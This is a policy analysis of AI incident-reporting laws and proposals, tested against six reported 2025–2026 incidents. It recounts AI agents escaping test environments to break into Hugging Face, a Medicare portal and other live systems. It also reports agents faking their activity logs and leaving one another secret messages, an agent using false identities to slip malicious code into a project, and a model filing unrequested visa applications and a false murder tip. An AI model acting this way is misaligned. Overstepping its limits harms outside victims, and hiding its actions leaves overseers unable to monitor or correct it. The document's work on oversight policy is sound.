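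An AI agency could publish examples of the same kind, including some small events that add up. Industry may supply part of the standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. However, developers would benefit from a lenient definition of "weakens", so a government should not let them set the standard alone.

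### Internal use and open weights

Ortega limits his proposal to models that the public can use, but notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its September guidelines covered only the reinforcement-learning stage of training, but in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

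Cases for the earlier stages could contain unusually clear claims. OpenAI now says that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. If a case claimed that no agent in the training cluster could reach the internet, a single successful connection would refute the claim, and nobody would have to work out what the agent intended.

Thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's training plan would be enough, but considers it far ahead of current practice if the company fully carries it out. OpenAI uses its reviews to decide whether a model may move to the next stage. Making a broken claim reportable to a government would require a separate legal duty.

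Open-weight models are harder to cover. Ortega leaves them for later research and suggests that the company hosting such a model might do the reporting. A host can see how its customers use the model, but it did not write the case and may not know what the developer claimed, so the developer would have to publish the case or at least share the claims with hosts.

The case could not rely on filters, because users can remove them. The developer would have to claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability even after fine-tuning. Outside researchers could test that claim and publish the result, so the developer might learn that it was false without monitoring anyone. But the developer would not know about an attacker who fine-tuned the model privately.

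### Models already rated dangerous

Once a developer has found that a model has an ability, it cannot honestly claim that the model lacks it. For example, OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, so an attack that demonstrated this capability would not contradict an honest national security case. If developers only had to report incidents that contradicted their claims of inability, they would have to file fewer reports about the most dangerous models than about weaker ones.

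Ortega's grid example avoids this problem because the developer admits that its model can help with a cyberattack, but claims that the safeguards are robust against jailbreaking (attempts to get around them). When the attacker succeeds, the event weakens that claim, so the developer reports it.

Rules on the physical security of nuclear sites work in a similar way. FindLaw's *Reportable Safeguards Events* (January 2025 text) covers acts that could reduce the effectiveness of security "below that committed to in a licensed physical security or contingency plan". The danger of nuclear material is already well known, so the benchmark for reporting is the level of protection the operator promised.

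A national security case for an AI model has to make precise claims. If the developer claims that nobody can bypass its filters, every successful jailbreak is an incident, however trivial. If it claims that the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and receives 100,000 of them in a month, 1,000 could get through without contradicting the claim, even if one of them led to an attack on a hospital. A case built on safeguards therefore needs claims about both the failure rate and the worst permitted outcome. It also needs claims about who has access, because a vetted tester could misuse Astra without bypassing any filter.

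Some safeguards would be easier to check than others. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and evaluation, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. A case could claim that staff meet this time limit, and the claim could be checked against the company's logs.

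OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so one layer may fail without causing harm. Under Ortega's definition, that failure would still be reportable if the case included a claim about that layer. The Moran bill's near-miss trigger, by contrast, would not cover harm that another safeguard had prevented. To keep the number of reports manageable, an AI rule could use the NRC's distinction between components and systems. A developer would not have to report a request that one filter missed if another filter in the same layer caught it, but would have to report a method that reliably defeated the whole layer.

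The NRC also requires a written report when a single cause could have disabled safety equipment in different systems. The equivalent in AI might be a jailbreak that defeats both a model's refusals and the separate program that monitors its answers. A national security case that treated the two safeguards as independent would have overstated the protection they gave, even if nobody had yet used the jailbreak in an attack.

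## How the definitions sort the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Between November 2025 and October 2026, developers, victims and a British government institute disclosed enough AI incidents to test these definitions. The six incidents below range from deliberate misuse by a state to unwanted visa applications.

### Six incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) calls this the largest cyberattack conducted with AI agents. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts, and told the authorities and the affected organisations.

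The breach of Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. They carried out about 17,600 actions but did not affect customers' other models or datasets, according to Hardwareluxx. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it did not know about the breach until Hugging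 Face disclosed it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September, a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Fischer and Presta add that most of the reported attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data.

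After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced that three Claude models had broken into live systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* dates the earliest break-in to April, about three months before Anthropic found it. A later search found a fourth incident.

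Anthropic then widened its review to milder cases, and on 8 October it told the State Department about the 20 visa applications. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports the department's count of one application in May and 19 in August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates both rounds to 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the August round in 2025. PJ Media also notes that Anthropic gave an example of a model that could not use a practice form and found the real one, but did not name the agency involved. The usual explanation for the visa applications, that the model was looking for a practice form, is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

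The UK AI Security Institute's July tests, in which one agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, caused no known harm. Eurasia Review counts 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs. The institute reported them on 4 August, and by October it had described extra network isolation and live monitoring for later tests.

### Thirty verdicts

The table applies each definition's wording to these facts, whether or not the rule was in force at the time. The deciding word or phrase is in italics. California officials gave the one verdict marked "official". The other 29 are interpretations that no authority has endorsed.

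Whether an incident contradicts a national security case depends on what the developer has claimed, so the last column assumes a case with two claims. The first is that safeguards stop customers from using the model for serious cyberattacks, and the second is that agents under test cannot break into outside systems. The second claim extends Ortega's proposal to internal testing.

| Incident | California's SB 53 | EU serious incident | Moran list | Control incident | National security case |
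|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Not met: *catastrophic risk* | Undecidable: *fundamental rights* | Met: *capabilities* | Not met: *uninstructed* | Met: *customers* |
| Hugging Face | Not met (official): probably *catastrophic risk* | Undecidable: *serious harm* | Met: *unauthorised access* | Met: *uninstructed* | Met: *break into* |
| Medicare portal | Not met: *catastrophic risk* | Not met: *serious harm* | Met: *unauthorised access* | Met: *uninstructed* | Met: *break into* |
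| Anthropic's July disclosures | Not met: *catastrophic risk* | Undecidable: *serious harm* | Undecidable: *designed to elicit* | Undecidable: *uninstructed* | Met: *break into* |
| Visa applications | Not met: *catastrophic risk* | Not met: *serious harm* | Undecidable: *unauthorised access* | Undecidable: *significant* | Not met: *break into* |
| British test runs | Not met: *against the developer* | Not met: *leads to* | Met: *unauthorised access* | Met: *uninstructed* | Undecidable: *weakens* |

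The espionage campaign might count as a serious incident in the EU if the group stole personal data, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. But the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems counts only large-scale, significant interference with rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The Moran bill covers the campaign only as evidence of what the model can do.

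Anthropic's July disclosures are the hardest to classify. The testers had told Claude to attack a target they described as simulated, but it attacked three real organisations. If the instruction covered whatever the model could reach, Claude did as it was told and the testers made the mistake. If it covered only the simulated target, the attacks were uninstructed. The US agencies count implicit limits, which favours calling this a control incident, but a model that believed the testers' description had no reason to think it was exceeding a limit. The Moran bill's exemption for tests is similarly hard to apply, because these tests were designed to elicit hacking.

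The classification of the visa applications depends on how officials describe them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the White House spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. But the form was open to anyone, so it is doubtful that the model gained unauthorised access to anything. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident. The model probably acted without instructions, but 20 incomplete forms are significant only if the threshold for significance is very low.

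In the British tests, the agent that used false identities deceived the project's maintainer, but SB 53 covers deception only when the target is the model's own developer. The Moran bill's near-miss trigger might apply, because the maintainer's refusal, rather than a safeguard, stopped the code. The effect on a national security case is unclear because the testers had removed some of the safeguards that the developer's claims might rest on.

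### California's answer

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached the same conclusion more tentatively in July. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers could apply, and it has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nothing published by then showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

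The evidence of deception has become stronger since Snow gave the state's answer. About two weeks later, in late August, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors it.

The clause also excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company or attack an outside firm, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside this exclusion. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

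The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was far from a mass-casualty disaster. However, several hundred agents coordinated an attack without human direction, which is close to the unsupervised conduct that SB 53 describes as dangerous. Snow's conclusion is probably correct given the wording, but it depends on a forecast of future harm that few people could have made confidently on 10 August.

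Arnold and Llerena object that the law gets the order wrong. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk has grown, but the law requires a report only if both are true. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would probably treat a similar breach in 2027 the same way.

California's attorney general has nonetheless announced an investigation into the incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if the governor had not vetoed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger. At the August hearing, the legislator who chairs the privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

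### The European inquiry

OpenAI did report the breach to the European Commission. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains.

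Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation has so far consisted of formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent developers its first requests on 29 August, while Bloomberg's sources say it approached OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that, as of early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found a violation, but if it does, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

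Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI's report. One dispute concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies to a model that escapes a test.

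A Commission official was firmer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This rule would be sensible, but it goes beyond the Act's wording, because OpenAI never meant to test its agents under real-world conditions. OpenAI also said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released. That argument would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market.

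The other dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the breach, because it caused none of the harms listed. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. "Serious harm to property" might cover a production database that its owner must investigate and secure again, or it might require lasting damage.

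Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in their Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the article for its doubt about the Act's coverage. So even on the more favourable reading, the Act covered this breach partly by luck.

OpenAI has also filed a report on an incident with even less measurable harm. In May 2026, thousands of its agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German programmers' wiki that they were only allowed to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which may have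 encouraged it to report whether or not the Act required it to. In both cases, the company's commitments and the publicity may have influenced its decision to report more than the legal definition did, so its reports are weak evidence that the definition works.

### What each kind of definition misses

None of the six incidents meets the harm test in SB 53. Three also fail the EU definition's test, and it is uncertain whether the other three meet it. Even a foreign state's use of Claude would not clearly have required a report.

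The control-incident definition covers the two OpenAI break-ins and the British tests. It excludes the espionage campaign, the only one of the six incidents that a hostile state carried out, because people directed the campaign and the definition covers only uninstructed actions.

The Moran list covers four of the six incidents, including the espionage campaign, but it also covers trivial events. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's October report included cases in which Claude got around restrictions to reach public data. On a strict reading, these cases are attempts to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access, so Anthropic would have to report them under the same trigger as the attack on Hugging Face.

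The national security case also covers four incidents, but only because of the claims the developer is assumed to have made. If the second claim were that agents under test never act on outside systems without permission, the visa applications and the German wiki would both contradict it. If the developer had made only the first claim, about misuse by customers, only the espionage campaign would clearly match.

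Data protection law in Britain and the EU avoids these arguments with a simpler definition. HSF Kramer explains that it defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss or disclosure of personal data or to unauthorised access to it, whether the cause is accidental or unlawful. Nobody has to decide whether an agent acted on instructions or meant to deceive. But the law covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a stolen exploit or to an agent that escapes without taking any personal data.

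Incidents involving many agents pose a further problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident on a single occasion. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Küsters describes them as a collective that shared exploits. An agency that assessed each agent separately could find hundreds of minor violations and miss the attack.

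The sample also favours definitions aimed at runaway agents, because five of the six incidents involve them. None involves stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon, two of the events a national security rule most needs to cover. The public mostly knows about incidents that a victim noticed or a company chose to disclose. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Successful thefts of weights may be even less likely to become public.

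### Security threats and embarrassments

The espionage campaign is the most serious of the six incidents when they are judged by what they made possible. A foreign state gained access to organisations it had chosen and could use what it learned long after Anthropic closed the accounts. Other states also learned from the campaign what they could do with a commercial model.

The Hugging Face breach caused less direct damage to national security but was an important warning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that it would probably lead to an indictment or sanctions. The comparison is useful for judging the agents' ability, but it overstates the harm. A state might have kept the stolen credentials for later use, while the agents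 were trying to get the answers to a test. Even so, agents with a different goal could have tampered with models and data that many organisations download from Hugging Face.

The British open-source case is a similar but smaller warning. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached everyone who installed the project's next version. The danger depends on how widely people used the project, but a reporting rule should cover such an attempt because only one person's judgement stopped it.

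The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July are harder to rank. A break-in to a defence supplier's network would be a national security matter, but one to a small shop's website probably would not. The cause was a faulty test setup, which developers can correct more easily than a model that tries to escape. But one of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, so the harm could have spread beyond the first victim.

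The Medicare breach seems to have been mainly a diplomatic embarrassment. An American company's agent entered an allied government's system, and the company handled the notification badly. Under the US test for cyber incidents, demonstrable harm to foreign relations can make an incident significant even if the data had little intelligence value. A statistics portal is a less sensitive target than patients' records, but an agent that can enter one government system might be able to enter another.

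The visa applications caused little more than embarrassment, and Anthropic described the impact of this group of cases as minimal. The same review found that Claude had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder on 18 July. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. It could have wasted police time or misled an investigation, but it would still have been a matter for the city's police. Yet the White House demanded immediate disclosure from the whole industry after the visa applications, eleven months after Anthropic had reported the espionage campaign.

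## Who judges whether an event is reportable, and by when

Ranking the six incidents by their importance to national security required developers' logs, victims' accounts and, for the espionage campaign, a judgement about which state was behind it. Nobody had all of this information when the incidents happened. A reporting rule therefore has to divide the decision about whether an event is reportable between developers and the government, and base its deadlines on what a developer can know at the time.

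### What the developer and the government each know

A developer can see which account sent a request, what the model generated, which tools an agent used and which outside computers it contacted. The developer also knows better than anyone what the model can do with its safeguards off. But the developer often doesn't know who is behind an account or why a particular target matters. Intelligence agencies may know both but can't see the developer's logs.

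A developer may lack the information to judge whether an incident threatens national security. Suppose an AI agent under test breaks into the server of an engineering firm with 40 employees. The developer knows that the firm is small and that the intrusion lasted ten minutes. The defence ministry knows that the firm makes parts for submarines, and an intelligence agency knows that a foreign service tried to enter the same server last year. If the rule requires the developer to judge whether the break-in threatened national security, the developer will probably conclude in good faith that it did not.

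Some developers can judge who is behind an attack, as Anthropic did when it linked the espionage campaign to the Chinese state. But a smaller developer may have no staff who track hostile groups, and no developer can tell from its logs what a foreign service plans to do with stolen files.

There is a strong argument for triggers that a developer can observe, such as an agent under test connecting to a computer outside the test, or a copy of the weights leaving the company. The government would grade the impact on national security after it received the report. Federal agencies have some practice at this, because they already assign severity levels to cyber incidents under Presidential Policy Directive 41. Officials might just file a report if they grade the impact as low, but they would send investigators and demand a fuller account if they grade it as high.

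Officials can also misjudge an event, as the reaction to the visa applications suggests. But they can revise a grade as they learn more, and they can't grade an event at all if the developer decides by itself that it is too unimportant to report.

People other than developers also notice incidents. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which staff reports identified most new incidents, while patients, their families and hospital risk managers helped identify others. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents urgently need independent reporting. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The models' developers would not see such a worm in their own logs. A rule can keep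 the legal duty to report on developers and still give victims and researchers a way to submit what they find.

### When a report is worth its cost

Observable triggers will produce some reports about events that turn out not to matter. This is acceptable if the expected benefit of reporting exceeds its cost. Let *c* be the cost of a report, *L* the loss that an early warning could avert, and *p* the probability that the warning averts it. The expected benefit is *p* × *L*, so reporting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

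The figures here are illustrative. If a report costs $20,000 in staff time at the company and the agency, and the possible loss is $200 million, reporting is worth the cost when *p* is above 0.01%. Suppose a thief who has copied a model's weights has a 10% chance of causing a loss of that size, and an early warning has a 5% chance of preventing it. Then *p* is 0.5% and the expected benefit is $1 million, 50 times the cost. A chatbot answer flagged by a filter might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss. Even if a warning had a 20% chance of preventing it, the expected benefit would be $40, far less than the cost of the report.

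Reporting may therefore be worthwhile for the public even when the developer thinks serious harm is very unlikely, but it may not be worthwhile for the developer. Suppose lawsuits and bad publicity add $2 million to the company's expected cost of reporting, and the company would bear only $20 million of the loss. Reporting then pays for the company only if *p* is above about 10%, roughly 1,000 times the public threshold. If the company thinks *p* is lower than that, it would keep the theft to itself.

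The formula also treats each report separately, although the same reviewers have to handle all of them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are about 300 times as frequent as events that cause harm. Suppose that AI causes two reportable harms a month, and that a government team has ten analysts who can each review ten reports a month.

| Threshold | Reports a month | Reviews the team can complete | Added to the backlog each month |
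|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Harm and all near misses | 602 | 100 | 502 |

After three months under the lower threshold, the team would have a backlog of about 1,500 reports, or 15 months of work. If it handled reports in the order they arrived, a new report of stolen model weights would wait behind all of them.

Sorting the reports first would help a great deal. One analyst spending 15 minutes on each new report would need about 150 hours, close to a full month's work. The other nine analysts could then review 90 reports in depth, or about 15% of the total. Such a quick sort would miss some serious reports, but far fewer than would go out of date waiting for review. Developers could also send minor near misses in a monthly batch, which would reduce the time spent on each one.

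The ratio of 300 to 1 may be wrong for AI, since it depends on what people count as a near miss and nobody has collected the data. The known cases of agents exceeding their limits suggest a smaller number. Even the unverified count of 80 in four months is 20 a month, a fifth of what the hypothetical team could handle.

The government may not have such a team. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still outlining the problem in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides that quotes the AI Action Plan's call to build federal capacity for responding to AI incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal for sharing safety information with governments, lists government resourcing among the things that would make reports more useful.

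### Deadlines and what starts them

Laws and proposals give developers from 24 hours to 15 days to report, but what starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. In a hypothetical case, an agent enters an outside company's server on day 0. Monitoring software raises an alert on day 20, and an engineer first reads it on day 30. By day 32 the developer has enough evidence to reasonably believe that its agent broke in, and it confirms this on day 45. The table assumes that the event meets each rule's definition.

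| Rule or proposal | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Discovering the danger | Day 33, if staff see the danger on day 32 |
| New York, other incidents | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or reasonable belief | Day 35 |
| Moran bill | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Day 39 |
| Trade group's proposal for cyber incidents | 72 hours | Confirmation | Day 48 |
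| California, other incidents | 15 days | Discovery | Day 47 or day 60 |

The trade group is the Information Technology Industry Council, whose recommendations appear in SC Media's *Tech industry pushes White House to use AI cyber defenses*. Its 72-hour deadline falls nine days later than the Moran bill's seven-day deadline because the 72 hours start only when the company has confirmed the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report. The council argues that agencies should hear about verified and significant incidents. This is sensible for routine cases, since an early report is more likely to be wrong, but officials need to hear about a theft or an attack in progress while the facts are still uncertain.

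California's reporting deadline runs from "discovery", which could mean the day the developer had good evidence of an incident or the day it was sure. Reasonable belief is a better test, although lawyers can also dispute when a belief became reasonable.

The Moran bill handles early uncertainty fairly well. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer reports each item "to the extent known at the time of submission" and must supplement the report as it learns more. The Secretary of Commerce must also require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill lets the Secretary decide the number of hours. A short first notice followed by a fuller account seems right for most security incidents.

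Different events also suit different deadlines. The US government's proposed rule for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure would allow 72 hours to report an incident but only 24 to report a ransom payment, according to the security site Tech Jacks Solutions. A company knows when it has paid a ransom, so it needs no time to investigate. A confirmed theft of model weights is similar. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks takes longer to check, and a week or two is probably soon enough if nobody outside the company has access to the model.

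None of these deadlines starts running on day 0, or on day 20 when the alert goes unread, so a developer that never looks at its logs may never have a deadline. In July, for example, Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised a delay of about two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a 24-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by two weeks at most.

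A rule could close this gap by treating some ignorance as knowledge, as American export law does. For example, the reporting period could begin once an alert about a serious breach had gone unresolved for 72 hours. In the invented case, the period would begin on day 23, and New York's deadline would fall on day 26 rather than day 35.

Such a rule would work only if the records survived and showed whose agent was responsible. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable attribution of agents. The Hugging Face breach supports both recommendations, since OpenAI took five days after the public announcement to identify its own agents as the cause.

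### The White House's demand and its legal force

The Super Intelligence Force's statement of October 2026 gave developers no discretion. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, quotes the force as saying that notifying the government and repairing the harm is "not optional". The force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and that it expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

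The statement included no penalty, and its legal force is doubtful. An advisory body cannot normally create a binding duty by announcing one, so officials would have to rely on existing law to punish a failure to report. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that he also named the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as possible enforcers. It also cites legal experts who warn that lawmakers did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

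These laws also mostly address harm or deception rather than a failure to report. The trade commission might act against a company that promised prompt disclosure and then hid an incident. Securities law might require a listed developer to tell investors about a theft of its most valuable model, but investors have little use for information about a near miss that cost the developer nothing. A government that wants to learn about near misses needs a statute or regulation that requires developers to report them.

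The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. At the same meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and another of its vice chairs, to design the reporting process. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the charter started a 120-day period for the task force's work, which would end around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them.

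Michael described progress on national reporting standards when the force met again on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) points out that the official account of the meeting did not say which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. The force had called disclosure "not optional" five weeks earlier, but whether it would be mandatory was apparently an open question again.

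Officials also changed their tone on liability. In October the force spoke of consequences, and its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as MeriTalk (2026) reported. Bloomberg later cited an unnamed official who said the force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News carried Bloomberg's account as *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

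Other accounts describe relief for different companies. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller reports that the task force wants regulators to spare companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA likewise refers to infrastructure providers that reveal attacks and weaknesses. On this reading, a bank hacked by an AI agent would get relief, but the agent's developer might not. Geller's account is somewhat more reliable on this point because it quotes the task force, though the task force may want to help both groups.

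Either way, the relief would be limited, because an agency can decide not to fine a company but can't stop a customer from suing. Existing legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats comes from a 2015 law that was due to expire in December 2026. Infobae notes that officials did not explain whether the new protection would replace that law or add to it.

### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

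The Moran bill would offer much firmer protection, because it would be a statute. Nobody could demand a developer's report during a lawsuit or use it as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. The same would apply to material the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

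Suppose a developer reports that its agent entered a hospital's network and delayed an operation, and the patient sues. The patient can't use the report or a memo that lawyers wrote only to prepare it. But the bill preserves liability based on independently obtained information, so the patient could use the hospital's own records and probably also server logs that the developer would have kept anyway.

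The patient may never learn that an agent was involved, because the bill exempts reports from disclosure under federal, state and local records laws and doesn't require anyone to notify victims. Preserving the patient's right to sue means little if only the developer and the government know what happened. A duty to tell identifiable victims would fix most of the problem without making the report admissible.

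The protection is weaker against the government. Officials may still use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and an export order like the one against Fable 5 would plausibly fit that exception. If a developer reported a serious bypass, a plaintiff could not quote the report against it, but its product could still be unavailable for weeks. Congress could hardly forbid officials to act on a real danger, so the better remedy is a published standard for restricting a model.

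GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, legal protections for companies that meet set conditions, to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes safe harbours for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. For a voluntary framework, it suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader arrangement in which companies receive immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

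The main worry is that immunity would protect negligence. A developer could leave a hacking test connected to the internet, report the resulting break-in the same day, and then have little reason to configure the next test properly. In comments published by LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty and argue that liability suits such conditions well. A court can judge a company's care after the event, when it knows more than a legislator could have known in advance.

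This objection is convincing against immunity for the incident itself, but weaker against a rule that protects only the report, because the company can still be held liable for its carelessness if other evidence proves it. A safe harbour could also exclude late or misleading reports, and repeat incidents whose cause the company had promised to fix.

The earlier calculation shows why legal protection alone is not enough. Suppose protection reduces the company's extra cost of reporting the theft from $2 million to $100,000. The company would then spend $120,000 on a report that saves it an expected $100,000, so it would still stay silent. If it had a 5% chance of getting caught, a fine of just over $400,000 would change its decision. Without protection, the fine would have to exceed $38 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that protection and penalties work best together, because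 protection makes a moderate fine sufficient.

Arnold's later comments also support a duty to report, with penalties. According to LawAI, he said after the agent break-ins of 2026 that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

### Secrecy and what others should learn

A good report can be dangerous because it may reveal how to bypass a safeguard that hundreds of millions of people still rely on, or reveal to a thief how much investigators know. A government office that collected such reports from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

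The Moran bill gives Commerce 180 days to create procedures for protecting sensitive reports and lets it share them with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, under the same restrictions on use. If a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. This allows some political oversight, but the bill does not provide for telling other developers or the public what went wrong.

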